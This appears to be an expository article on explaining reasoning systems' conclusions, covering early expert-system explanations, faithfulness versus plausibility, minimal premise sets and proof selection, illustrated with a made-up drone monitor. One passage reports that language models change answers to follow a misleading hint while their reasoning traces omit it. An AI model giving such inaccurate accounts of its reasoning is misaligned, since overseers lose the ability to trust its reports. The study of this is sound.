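# Explaining a reasoning system's conclusion by its most influential premises and steps

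## Derivations, explanations and what it means for a summary to be faithful

A reasoning system is a computer program that works in steps from given information to a conclusion. Some of these programs apply rules that people have written in a logical language. Others are language models, which generate text and can write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is often longer than anyone who has to act on the conclusion will read, so designers offer a short explanation that names the facts and steps that mattered most. Choosing those facts and steps is partly a technical problem and partly a problem of trust, because a short explanation can read well and still misreport how the program reached its answer. Builders of medical advice programs faced both problems in the 1970s.

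### What a derivation contains

A derivation consists of the premises, intermediate results and inference steps that lead to a conclusion. A premise is a fact, rule or assumption that the derivation uses without deriving it. An inference step produces a new statement from a set of statements. An intermediate result is a new statement that is used in further steps, and the conclusion is the statement somebody wanted to know about. A derivation can be drawn as a graph, with arrows running from the statements that go into each step to the statement that comes out. The graph has no cycles, because a cycle would mean that a statement was used to derive itself.

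A made-up drone monitor is small enough to show all the parts. The monitor holds four facts: vibration is high (v), the balance score is low (b), the battery is hot (h) and the drone is flying (f). It also has three fixed rules, in which i stands for imbalance and w for a warning to land:

- R1: v and b give i
- R2: i and f give w
- R3: h and f give w

In the run it logged, the monitor applied R1 to v and b to obtain i, then R2 to i and f to obtain w. It never applied R3. The recorded derivation therefore has five premises (the facts v, b and f, and the rules R1 and R2), two inference steps, one intermediate result and one conclusion. The hot battery does not appear in it, although h was true and R3 would have derived the same warning from h and f.

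A conclusion that follows in more than one way is overdetermined. If b is removed from the monitor's facts, w still follows through h and f, but if f is removed, no rule yields w. So a pilot who asks what the monitor did should hear about vibration and balance, while an engineer who asks which facts would have been enough also needs to hear about the battery. The engineer is asking about minimal premise sets, which are sets of premises that suffice for the conclusion but would no longer suffice if any premise were removed.

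### Why a full derivation explains badly

A two-step derivation needs no summary, but longer ones can be hard to use, and length is only part of the problem. Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' recorded knowledge to particular cases, at first explained their conclusions by printing an edited derivation, or "proof trace". Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, described several problems with these traces. They followed the structure of the knowledge base, which often made them hard for users to follow. They included internal arithmetic and reported a deduction again each time the program repeated it. They gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview, and they took no account of what the user already knew. Gilbert thought a trace might well help an engineer debug the rules, but that most other readers would need to know the rules already to learn anything general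 from seeing them applied once.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout 1983) reprints a poor explanation from a program for dosing the heart drug digitalis. The patient had myxedema, a thyroid condition that makes digitalis riskier. Once the program had established the condition, it added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to a list of reasons. Only the factor of 0.67 matters to a physician, since it lowers the dose, but the printout had no direct statement that the dose was going down. The other steps were bookkeeping to keep track of why the program had reduced the dose, so steps taken for the sake of explanation made the explanation worse.

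### What early expert systems could explain

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, set the pattern for such explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the builders' own history, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command, RULE, which printed the rule in the programming language LISP that the program was trying. The group then had the program translate its rules into English. Randall Davis replaced RULE with WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain of goals, and added HOW to move back down.

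*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a sample session with MYCIN. At question 15 MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program displays Rule 037. Three of its conditions already hold: the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped, and can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to a certain family of gut bacteria. Another WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the exact organism. The user then asks HOW the program established the point about oxygen, and gets Rule 027. When the user asks HOW it established the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question, because the gram stain is a premise the user supplied. In the drone monitor, asking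 HOW about the warning would produce R2, asking about imbalance would produce R1, and asking about vibration would end at a fact.

MYCIN drew these answers from a log that Scott and colleagues called the history tree. For every goal, the log stored the question put to the user or the rules tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. The program could therefore also answer questions about conclusions it had not drawn. Gilbert's complaint that proof traces leave out failed rules applies to a bare derivation, but MYCIN's log included those rules. An explainer working from the drone monitor's log has less information, because that log records only two successful steps and nothing about R3.

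William Clancey found the limits of the method when he tried to teach with it. The tutoring program GUIDON was meant to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. One rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. The drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule does not include this reason, as Clancey (1983) pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. The rules also did not explain the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it may have considered alcoholism before steroids simply because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. Clancey also noticed that physicians who believed and followed such rules very often could not explain why the rules were correct. The missing justification may never have been a step in anybody's reasoning, in which case no log of the reasoning could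 have contained it.

Swartout found the same gap by observing users. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the digitalis program and asked Swartout questions aloud, which he tried to answer. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which a printed trace could show. Some were unsure what a question on the screen meant, such as whether "stable" kidney function could also be abnormal. Others wanted a justification. One, reading the recommendations, asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The answer was that the patient faced surgery, which can raise sensitivity to digitalis. The old program could not have produced that answer. The trials were informal and had no formal analysis, so they show that users ask for justifications but not how often.

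Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program automatically and recorded how it did so. The designer supplied a model of medical causes, in which low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make the heart more liable to a dangerous rhythm. The designer also supplied general principles of treatment, including one that reduces a drug's dose when a finding in the patient adds to the drug's dangers. An automatic programmer matched this principle against the causal model, found that it applied to potassium and calcium, and wrote a check for each. It stored each refinement in a tree that ran from the goal of administering digitalis down to elementary operations. When a physician questioned why the program asked for a potassium reading, the explainer used that tree to print the causal explanation that low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous rhythm more likely,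 so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low.

Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, sorted the results of this period into three kinds of explanation. In the paper's example, a program has concluded that a clogged fuel filter stopped a car's engine. A trace explanation cites the spluttering that the user reported and the rule linking it to the filter. A strategic explanation gives the reason the program checked the fuel system first. A deep explanation describes how a clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor. Southwick wrote that without the extra knowledge, "shallow rules give shallow explanations". XPLAIN had this knowledge, but Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, called its explanations excellent and added that their content seemed best suited to the engineer.

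Other designers kept the trace but shortened it. According to Southwick, Davis's program TEIRESIAS used a rule's certainty as a crude measure of how little the reader would learn from it. The program could omit highly certain rules, such as definitions, because it treated them as common knowledge. This makes some sense, but a highly certain rule can still be important to an explanation. All three of the drone monitor's rules are certain, so such a filter would remove R1 and R2 and leave a warning with no reasoning to support it.

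### Faithful to the record, faithful to the computation

An explanation can become inaccurate when it leaves things out or rewords them. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed fidelity as their first requirement, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. To ensure this, they wanted the explainer to build its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. They ruled out sentences a programmer had written in advance, because these may not be updated when the program changes.

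Wick was drawn to nearly the opposite idea, "reconstructive" explanation, in which a separate process looks at parts of what the system did and works out plausible connections between them. The explanation can then differ from the system's reasoning, and the explainer could substitute an easier method for a user who could not follow the actual one. Wick observed that human experts do much the same, because they remember only fragments of how they solved a problem. This may be a good way to teach somebody why a conclusion is right, but as an account of what the system did, it lacks the guarantee Moore and Paris wanted.

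Their dispute is about how an explanation relates to the record, which is what the system has stored of its reasoning. For a logic-based system, the record is a logged proof. For a language model, it is a reasoning trace, the text that the model writes while working towards an answer. A summary is faithful to the record if every step it reports is in the record and it does not misstate any step's role. For the monitor's warning, "The drone was out of balance in flight" is faithful. "The battery was hot" is not, because the record contains no such step. "High vibration alone triggered the warning" is also unfaithful. The record does contain v, but R1 needed b as well.

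A separate question is whether the record is faithful to the computation, meaning that it names what in fact produced the answer. This question hardly arises for a logic-based system, because the logged proof is the reasoning. The monitor issued its warning by applying R1 and R2, and the log lists those applications. The record can still be unfaithful because of ordinary software errors or processing outside the rules. For example, MYCIN's explainer had access to the rules but not to the code that decided which rule to try next. According to Scott and colleagues, its designers had built their own knowledge of that code into the routines that answered questions. If somebody had changed the code without updating the routines, MYCIN would have given false accounts of its control decisions while still quoting its rules correctly.

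A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Suppose a model receives the drone's four facts and three rules and writes that vibration is high and the balance score low, so the drone is out of balance, and since it is flying it should land. This text matches the monitor's log, but the hot battery may have determined the model's answer, and the sentences about balance may have made no difference. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this kind of failure. When a misleading hint is added to a question, the model changes its answer to match the hint, but its reasoning trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

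An accurate summary of such a trace would repeat its flaw. Conversely, if the hot battery actually produced the model's answer, a summary that cites the battery is correct about the computation but unfaithful to a trace about balance. In practice, nobody could rely on such a summary without evidence from outside the trace.

Researchers use "faithful" for both relations, which causes much confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to an input text from faithfulness to a model's internal decision-making, and notes that many researchers mix them up. When the input is a reasoning trace and the output is a summary of it, faithfulness to the input is close to what faithfulness to the record means here. Checking a summary line by line against the trace establishes only this kind of faithfulness.

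The relation to the computation is much harder to define and test. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) quotes an earlier complaint that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness and that researchers tend to define it by whatever test they are running. It adds that existing tests check only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the matter as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available proxies can disagree across tasks and models. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes that if a model depends on a written step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. Checking this requires an experiment, however carefully one reads the trace.

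### Faithful, sound, complete and plausible

People often call an explanation faithful when they mean that it is sound, with true premises and steps that follow. "The battery was hot and the drone was flying, so a warning was due" is sound by the monitor's rules, but it is unfaithful if offered as the reason for the logged warning. Faithful explanations of unsound reasoning matter more for safety. If the vibration sensor had broken and v was false, "The monitor inferred imbalance from high vibration and a low balance score" would still report exactly what happened, and it would show an engineer where to look. A summariser that corrected the reasoning without saying so would remove the evidence of the fault. *Measuring AI Reasoning* makes the same distinction for language models, noting that a trace may reflect what a model relied on and still be wrong.

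A complete explanation includes everything that mattered. "High vibration was one of the grounds for the warning" is faithful to the record but incomplete, since it omits the balance score and the fact that the drone was flying. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) instead defines faithfulness to include completeness and soundness, alongside causal relevance and causal dependence. That is a reasonable requirement for a full reasoning trace offered as an account of how a model works. But summaries omit things on purpose, so almost any summary would count as unfaithful under that definition, whatever it left out. If the terms are kept separate, a critic can make the more useful complaint that a summary reports real steps but omits one the reader needed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives another reason to separate them: a trace can help cause an answer and still omit information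 from the prompt that mattered.

An explanation is plausible when it convinces a reader. "A chipped propeller was shaking the drone" might convince any pilot who has seen a chipped propeller, but the monitor's facts and rules don't include a propeller. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which set out the contrast between plausible and faithful explanations for language software, gives the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written. The generator learns to sound like a person explaining a decision, but nothing in its training ties its text to how the model decided. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

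Faithfulness does not make a text usable either. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that a trace can be accurate or faithful and still leave users struggling to find an error in it or judge how far to trust the answer. Southwick had proposed that a good explanation from an expert system equips its user to act on the conclusion or refute it. For example, a pilot who is told that the warning rests on vibration and balance can inspect the rotors, but one who is told about a propeller that the monitor never registered may replace it and not understand why the warning returns.

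## Finding the smallest set of premises that suffices

Either of two sets of facts would have been enough for the drone monitor's warning: a hot battery in flight (h and f), or high vibration with a low balance score in flight (v, b and f). In a knowledge base with thousands of statements, nobody could find such sets by reading. Researchers in several fields have developed ways to compute them, often reinventing one another's techniques.

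### One idea under several names

Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, defines the idea for a wide range of logics. If a conclusion c follows from a set of premises O, a subset M of O is a minimal premise set for c when c follows from M but not from any proper subset of M. Other minimal sets may be smaller. For example, {v, b, f} is minimal even though {h, f} has fewer members, because the conclusion no longer follows if any member of {v, b, f} is removed. The definition assumes that extra premises never cancel a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. The monitor's rules have this property, but a rule such as "land if the battery is hot, unless the pilot has switched off the alarm" does not.

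An engineer who trusts the rules can hold them fixed and look only for sets of facts, as in the drone example below. If the rules could be removed too, the two minimal sets would be {h, f, R3} and {v, b, f, R1, R2}.

In work on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field such as medicine, a minimal premise set is called a justification and an ontology's statements are called axioms. In constraint solving, a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. Proof by contradiction connects the two, because a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when those premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true. So if "no warning" is added to the drone's fixed rules, h and f contradict them, and so do v, b and f. Removing any fact from either set ends that set's contradiction. *Efficient MUS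 Enumeration of Horn Formulae with Applications to Axiom Pinpointing* (Arif, Mencía and Marques-Silva, 2015) uses this translation to find justifications in medical ontologies, with a fixed group of background clauses included in every set.

The database version is why-provenance, which explains why a record appears in the answer to a query. Borgwardt (2026), in *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*, a talk on the logics behind many ontologies, lists justification, MUS and why-provenance as names for the same thing. But the database definition is looser, because it allows sets that are not minimal. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, give the example of a table with the records t = (1, 2) and t′ = (1, 3). One query copies the table. Another copies each record only if some record has the same first value, which is always true because every record matches itself.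 Both queries return the same answers, but the why-provenance of (1, 2) contains only the set {t} for the first query and the two sets {t} and {t, t′} for the second. Discarding the non-minimal set {t, t′} gives both queries the same why-provenance.

When rules are recursive, an explanation can include facts that the conclusion doesn't need. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Milani and Pieris, 2026) describes a database of five facts about which points are accessible. Two of the facts are enough to show that point d is accessible from point a. But a derivation can also go from a to b and c, back to a, and then to d. This detour uses all five facts, so the whole database also counts as an explanation. They can exclude it by requiring each statement in a derivation to be derived the same way wherever it appears.

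### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find a minimal premise set is to start with all the premises and go through them once. The program removes each premise in turn, tests whether the conclusion still follows from those that remain, and puts the premise back if it doesn't. The table shows two runs on the drone's facts.

| Test | Order v, b, h, f | Order h, v, b, f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without v, R3 still gives w: v stays out | Without h, R1 and R2 still give w: h stays out |
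| 2 | Without b, R3 still gives w: b stays out | Without v, no w: v goes back |
| 3 | Without h, no w: h goes back | Without b, no w: b goes back |
| 4 | Without f, no w: f goes back | Without f, no w: f goes back |
| Result | {h, f} | {v, b, f} |

Both results are correct, but a mechanic would check different parts of the drone depending on which one the program gave. The explanation depends on the order in which the program tries the facts, which might just be the order of lines in a file.

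One pass is enough because of monotonicity. In the second run, the warning disappears without v even though b and f are still there. It would also disappear without v if fewer facts were left, so the program never needs to test v again. The algorithm therefore tests each premise exactly once. Rodler (2020), in *DynamicHS*, notes that for every available method, the worst-case number of tests grows at least in proportion to the number of premises. Each test can be very slow in an expressive logic.

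Deletion was still the main approach when Ijima and Yawata (2026) trained a neural network to predict which constraints to drop (*Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*). The network makes a series of deletions without testing after each one. If these remove the contradiction, the program restores constraints in reverse order until the contradiction returns, then runs ordinary deletion on what is left. A bad prediction slows the search, but the final set is still minimal.

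### Finding every minimal set

A program can find the remaining sets by removing a premise from each set it already has and searching again. Raymond Reiter made this into a systematic tree search in 1987, and Rodler sets out the steps. Suppose the first run on the drone found {h, f}. Any other minimal set must lack h or f, so the search splits in two. Without f, no rule gives w, and that branch ends. Without h, the deletion algorithm finds {v, b, f}, so the search splits again, removing v, b or f as well as h. Removing h and v prevents the warning, as does removing h and b. Removing h and f needs no test, since removing f alone already prevents the warning. No branches remain, so {h, f} and {v, b, f} are the only minimal sets.

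The search has also found the minimal removals that stop the warning, which are {f}, {h, v} and {h, b}. Each is a hitting set, meaning that it shares at least one fact with every minimal premise set. The minimal premise sets are also the minimal hitting sets of the removals. A set that shares a fact with all three removals must contain f, along with either h or both v and b, so the minimal ones are {h, f} and {v, b, f}. For somebody repairing a faulty knowledge base, the removals are candidate repairs.

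Some programs compute all the removals first and derive the premise sets from them. Arif and colleagues point out that this fails when there are few premise sets but a huge number of removals. If each of 20 separate pairs of faults could trigger the warning, there would be only 20 minimal premise sets but 2²⁰ removals, more than a million, because a removal has to take one fault from every pair.

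Programs such as MARCO avoid the wait by looking for both at once. In each round, MARCO picks a collection of premises that is as large as possible among those it hasn't ruled out. If the conclusion follows, MARCO shrinks the collection to a minimal premise set and rules out every collection that contains that set. If the conclusion doesn't follow, it rules out the collection and every subset of it. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) calls the general pattern the seed-shrink scheme. The number of rounds equals the number of minimal premise sets plus the number of minimal removals, so the drone example takes five. The example with 20 pairs would still take over a million rounds to finish, but MARCO reports premise sets as it finds them.

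Any method that lists every minimal premise set can take exponential time, because there can be exponentially many sets. Suppose a drone needs n safety checks before take-off, and either of two sensors can establish each check. Every minimal premise set contains one sensor reading per check, so there are 2ⁿ sets, which is 1,024 for ten checks. Peñaloza gives an example with the same count, where the premises are arrows in a graph and each minimal set is a path. Even a short list can take a long time to complete. For the simple logic used in large medical ontologies, no algorithm is guaranteed to list all the sets in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

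Instead of listing every minimal set, a system can report the premises that belong to all of them. A premise belongs to all of them exactly when the conclusion no longer follows when that premise alone is removed. For the drone, only f meets this condition. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) gives an algorithm for finding these premises that is no slower in the worst case than finding a single minimal set. Sometimes no premise belongs to every set. In Rodler's worked example, five statements yield four minimal sets for the conclusion "not A", and two of those sets have no statement in common. One contains "if A then B" and "if A then not B", and the other contains "if A then not C", "if B then C" and "if A then B or C".

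Calautti and colleagues instead show the user a few sets that differ as much as possible. They measure the distance between two sets by counting the facts that appear in only one of them. The distance between {h, f} and {v, b, f} is three, because h, v and b each appear in only one set. The program looks for the k sets with the largest total distance. This problem is NP-hard even for a fixed query with a single rule, and exact solutions were practical only for k up to three. An approximation that guarantees at least half the best total handled larger k, mostly in well under a second. But distance doesn't measure importance, so the selection could include a set that no reader would care about.

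### Starting from the system's own inferences

The methods so far treat the reasoner as a black box, using it only to test whether a conclusion follows, which can be wasteful. In *Justification Oriented Proofs in OWL* (the Web Ontology Language), Horridge, Parsia and Sattler give the example of SNOMED, a medical ontology with roughly 400,000 axioms, whose justifications contain fewer than ten axioms on average. Plain deletion would run about 400,000 tests and discard almost every axiom.

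A modified reasoner can instead keep track of the axioms it uses. Peñaloza describes a low-overhead version called the grey-box approach, in which the reasoner stops at its first derivation of the conclusion and the deletion algorithm then runs only on the premises of that derivation. The drone's log contains v, b and f, so the algorithm makes three tests instead of four, skipping h. The reduction is trivial here but very large for SNOMED. The glass-box approach, which records enough to find all the minimal sets, is harder. The reasoner has to explore every derivation, which means switching off optimisations that make it fast, and some reasoners that normally finish may then run forever.

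The most successful variant turns each possible inference into an if-then clause in propositional logic and passes the clauses to a fast solver. The clauses stay fixed, and only the original axioms can be removed. In 2020 PULi, a program of this kind, was the only system that could compute all the justifications for all 5,415,670 simple conclusions that follow from SNOMED.

### Removing unused parts of a premise

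A premise in a minimal set can still contain more information than the conclusion needs. Suppose a maintenance computer sends the monitor a single record, m, stating that vibration is high, the balance score is low and the battery is hot. Then {m, f} is the only minimal premise set. Neither premise can be removed, but a mechanic reading the set cannot tell that m contains two separate grounds for the warning. If a program splits m into its three parts, the minimal sets {h, f} and {v, b, f} reappear.

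Horridge and colleagues call a justification laconic if its axioms have no superfluous parts and the remaining parts are as weak as possible, meaning they claim no more than the conclusion requires. For example, if the battery is at 80 degrees and R3 applies to any temperature above 60, the laconic premise is "the battery is above 60 degrees".

However, a laconic premise may not appear anywhere in the knowledge base. An engineer who searches for "above 60 degrees" will find only a reading of 80. Horridge and colleagues therefore describe a proof format that links each laconic statement to an original axiom that implies it.

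### Correct sets that readers cannot follow

A reader given the right premises may still not see why the conclusion follows. Horridge and colleagues report an exploratory study in which people from various backgrounds tried to understand justifications from real ontologies. Many worked well as explanations, but others were difficult or impossible to follow. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor a failure rate, so it shows that some justifications are hard to follow but not how common these are.

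One of the hard cases has only five premises:

- No person is a movie.
- Everything R-rated is a "CatMovie".
- Every CatMovie is a movie.
- A thing is R-rated exactly when it has a thriller script or all its violence levels are high.
- Anything with a violence level is a movie.

The conclusion is that there can be no persons. The phrase "all its violence levels are high" is easy to misread because it is automatically true of anything that has no violence level. Any such thing is therefore R-rated, and so a movie. Anything that does have a violence level is a movie by the last premise. Everything is therefore a movie, but no person is a movie. Readers who missed the intermediate conclusion that everything is a movie generally failed to understand the justification, and some doubted that it was one.

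In another case, fifteen premises entail that the Daily Mirror is a newspaper. Rex is Mick's pet, and anything with a pet is a person, so Mick is a person. Mick is also male and drives a white van, so he is a "white van man" under the ontology's definitions. White van men read only tabloids, Mick reads the Daily Mirror, and tabloids are newspapers. No step is very hard, but the premises are of many types and the reader has to work out which ones fit together. Horridge and colleagues describe such justifications as tedious and therefore difficult.

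They also built a score to predict which justifications will be hard to understand. For example, each type of axiom adds 10 points, and an unstated consequence that some category covers everything adds 50. They based the weights partly on the exploratory study and partly on intuition, and left detailed user studies to future work. Relying on the exact numbers would be risky, but the movie example suggests that the number of premises is a poor guide to difficulty. Borgwardt (2026) similarly concludes that justifications are often enough, but that complex reasoning or novice users may require the steps of a proof.

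### Which premises the system used

The premises in a minimal set are not ranked. If v, b and f are the only facts, removing any one of them stops the warning, so there is no basis in {v, b, f} for telling a pilot that vibration mattered more than being in flight. Comparing the sets helps a little, since f belongs to both and h to only one, but assigning weights from that comparison requires a separate measure of contribution.

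A more serious problem for an explanation is that the set may not match what happened. The run that tries v first returns {h, f}, although the monitor never applied R3, and nothing in the output indicates this mismatch with the record.

Starting from the logged premises fixes this for the drone, but not in general. Suppose the monitor has a fourth rule, R4, which derives w from v, h and f, and that it applied R4 in some run. The log lists v, h and f. The deletion algorithm drops v, because R3 would give the warning from h and f alone, and returns {h, f}. But the monitor did use the vibration reading, and if the vibration sensor was broken, an engineer who saw only {h, f} would have no reason to check it. Treating the rules as removable premises solves this case. The algorithm then keeps v, because R3 isn't in the log and nothing else gives w without v. Why-provenance would also keep {v, h,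 f}, but it would list that set alongside {h, f} and {v, b, f} without marking which one the monitor had used.

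## Choosing and shortening a proof

A minimal premise set omits the reasoning between the premises and the conclusion, and it can also omit premises that the system used. A proof includes that reasoning. But a conclusion can have many proofs, some very long, so a program that uses a proof as an explanation must choose one and often shorten it.

### Proofs as parts of a hypergraph

In *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020) collect all the admissible inference steps into a directed hypergraph, a graph in which one arrow can start from several points at once. This suits inference steps such as R1, which needs both v and b to give i. A proof is a part of the hypergraph that starts from premises and ends in the conclusion. It has no cycles, and it derives each intermediate result in only one way.

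The drone's hypergraph has six statements (v, b, h, f, i and w) and three arrows, one for each rule. It contains two proofs of the warning. The battery proof goes from h and f straight to w. The imbalance proof goes from v and b to i, then from i and f to w.

Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures*, compare three ways to measure a proof:

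- Size is the number of different statements in the proof.
- Tree size counts a statement again each time the proof uses it. A premise has tree size 1. A derived statement has 1 plus the tree sizes of all the statements that go into its step.
- Depth is the number of steps on the longest path from a premise to the conclusion. A premise has depth 0. A derived statement has 1 plus the greatest depth among the statements that go into its step.

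| Proof of the warning | Size | Tree size | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery: h, f, w | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Imbalance: v, b, i, f, w | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Size and tree size differ only when a proof uses a statement more than once. Suppose the monitor orders an emergency landing if both the motors and the frame are at risk. Imbalance establishes each risk. Two special sensor readings also establish the risk to the motors, and another two establish the risk to the frame. A proof through imbalance contains v, b, i, the two risks and the landing order, so its size is six. Its tree size is nine, because v, b and i count once for each risk. A proof from the four sensor readings scores seven on both measures. The imbalance proof is therefore better by size but worse by tree size.

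### Finding the best proof

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map, also works for tree size and depth once somebody adapts it to hypergraphs. Alrabbaa and colleagues' version goes as follows:

1. Give each premise a proof consisting of that premise alone.
2. Among the statements that have a proof but are not yet settled, settle the one whose proof has the lowest score.
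3. Look for steps whose starting statements are now all settled. For each one, join the proofs of those statements and score the result. Keep it if it is the first proof of that step's conclusion or beats the current one.
4. Go back to 2 until every statement with a proof is settled.

In the drone example, with proofs scored by tree size, each of the four facts starts with a score of 1. After the algorithm settles them, R1 gives i a score of 3 and R3 gives w a score of 3. Settling i makes R2 available, but proving w with R2 would score 5, so the algorithm keeps the battery proof from R3.

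Once the algorithm has chosen a proof for a statement, it never has to revisit that statement. A proof always scores at least as much as any proof inside it, so a proof built later from higher-scoring parts cannot score lower than the one already chosen. The algorithm also needs to keep only one proof per statement, because replacing part of a proof with a lower-scoring one never raises the total. It therefore runs in time polynomial in the size of the hypergraph.

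Size lacks this second property. In the emergency landing example, the smallest proof of the motor risk alone uses the two sensor readings and has three statements, while the proof through imbalance has four. The frame risk also has proofs of these two sizes. Joining the two smallest proofs gives a proof with seven statements, but a proof that derives imbalance once and uses it for both risks has only six. To find the smallest proof, a program therefore has to consider combinations of choices, and there can be exponentially many.

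Alrabbaa and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding a proof of least size is NP-hard, by a reduction from the hitting set problem. For example, suppose each of the drone's ten safety checks before take-off can be established by any of several sensors, and some sensors can serve several checks. A proof that the drone is ready contains the ten checks, the conclusion and each different sensor it uses. The smallest proof therefore uses the fewest sensors that cover every check, and finding them is a hitting set problem. The difficulty disappears under tree size, which counts a sensor again for each check that uses it, so every choice of sensors scores 21.

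These results assume that the program already has the whole hypergraph. In more expressive logics, the hypergraph can be exponentially larger than the knowledge base, so an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the hypergraph may still take far too long.

The difference between size and tree size may matter little in practice. Alrabbaa and colleagues took 1,573 conclusions from real ontologies, all distinct even after renaming, and searched for the smallest proof of each one under each measure. The two searches always found the same proof, except that the tree version repeated reused statements. The Dijkstra-like search was usually slower on small hypergraphs but faster on larger ones.

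### The shortest proof and the logged run

All three measures select the battery proof, although the monitor never applied R3. Like a minimal premise set, the neatest proof explains why the conclusion holds, not how this run reached it.

If the explanation is meant to describe the run, the search can use only steps in the log. For the drone, this leaves only R1 and R2, so the five-statement proof is the only one available. Some reasoners make this easy. ELK, a fast reasoner for the simple logic used in large medical ontologies, returns a hypergraph of only the steps it performed, so the shortest proof in it contains only those steps. But ELK may have derived the conclusion in more than one way. If the drone's monitor had issued its warning through R2 and applied R3 afterwards, the log would contain both proofs, and a search for the shortest would again return the battery proof. An explainer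 would need the order of the steps to know which proof came first.

### Short, shallow and easy to follow

The choice of inference rules also affects a proof's shape. In *The Shape of EL Proofs*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025) proved the same 1,573 conclusions with three published sets of rules, called Elk, Textbook and Envelope. Textbook can combine two derived statements in one step, while the other two sets usually require one of the statements to come directly from the ontology. As expected, Textbook's proofs were shallower than those from both other sets in 1,503 cases.

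A shallow proof suits a reader who suspects an error and follows one branch back to its source. It can be worse for somebody reading from top to bottom, who has to remember each statement until the proof uses it. Cutwidth measures this burden. When the proof is written as a list, the score of an ordering is the largest number of arrows that cross between any two neighbouring statements, and the cutwidth is the lowest score that any ordering achieves. The imbalance proof scores two in the order v, b, i, f, w. Moving f to the front raises the score to three, because the reader then has to remember throughout the argument about balance that the drone is flying.

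Textbook proofs had a higher cutwidth than Elk proofs in 1,486 cases and never a lower one. Elk proofs were smaller than Textbook proofs in 584 cases and smaller than Envelope proofs in 1,025. Elk steps were simpler on average in most cases, according to a difficulty score based on one that Horridge and colleagues proposed. Alrabbaa and colleagues found no clear winner, but thought Elk was better for most explanations and Textbook was useful where a deep proof would need too much scrolling. Some of the difference may come from the software, which returned only one proof per conclusion and seemed biased towards shallow ones.

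Size is also easy to reduce in an unhelpful way. The general definition of a proof allows any valid step, so a program could jump from v, b and f to w and save a statement by leaving out imbalance. Such a jump is sometimes the best explanation. But with one such jump, the puzzle about persons and movies in the previous section would have a proof of only six statements (five premises and a conclusion), and many readers could not see why it was valid.

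### Removing and merging steps

A program can merge steps systematically by eliminating terms one at a time. If it eliminates "imbalance" from R1 and R2, it leaves a single rule that v, b and f give w. Alrabbaa and colleagues build whole proofs this way in the 2020 work and call the method forgetting. The result depends on the order of elimination. These proofs often did better than ELK's on measures of complexity, but their steps don't follow a fixed list of rules, so a reader may have to think harder about each one.

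Other systems base their cuts on what a reader can be expected to know. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, describe a five-step procedure by Helmut Horacek for presenting machine-made proofs:

1. Translate the proof into a style of reasoning closer to a person's.
2. Reduce it to its essential arguments, given what the user knows.
3. Expand any inference that people find hard.
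4. Omit trivial premises and steps, along with axioms that the reader can work out from the premises and the result.
5. Reorganise what is left into a coherent order.

The third step makes the proof longer, which no search for the smallest proof would do. In the movie puzzle, this step would restore the missing intermediate conclusion that everything is a movie.

Inference Web, a system from the early 2000s for explaining answers drawn from many web sources, rewrote proofs into a form "more amenable for human consumption". Blom and colleagues say its publications don't spell out the rewriting rules, but they suppose the rules hid intermediate inferences and the reasoner's basic logical steps. Without the rules, readers can't tell from a rewritten proof what kinds of step are missing.

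Blom and colleagues did specify their own rules. Their explainer works on proofs from Consensus, a system that detects events such as illegal fishing from ship positions and written reports. It turns each proof into a graph and can apply three kinds of abstraction:

- *Flatten Logic* removes restatements of known facts and steps that merely join facts with "and".
- *Flatten Rules* removes the rules that connect premises to a conclusion.
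- *Filter Knowledge* removes background facts that the user is likely to know.

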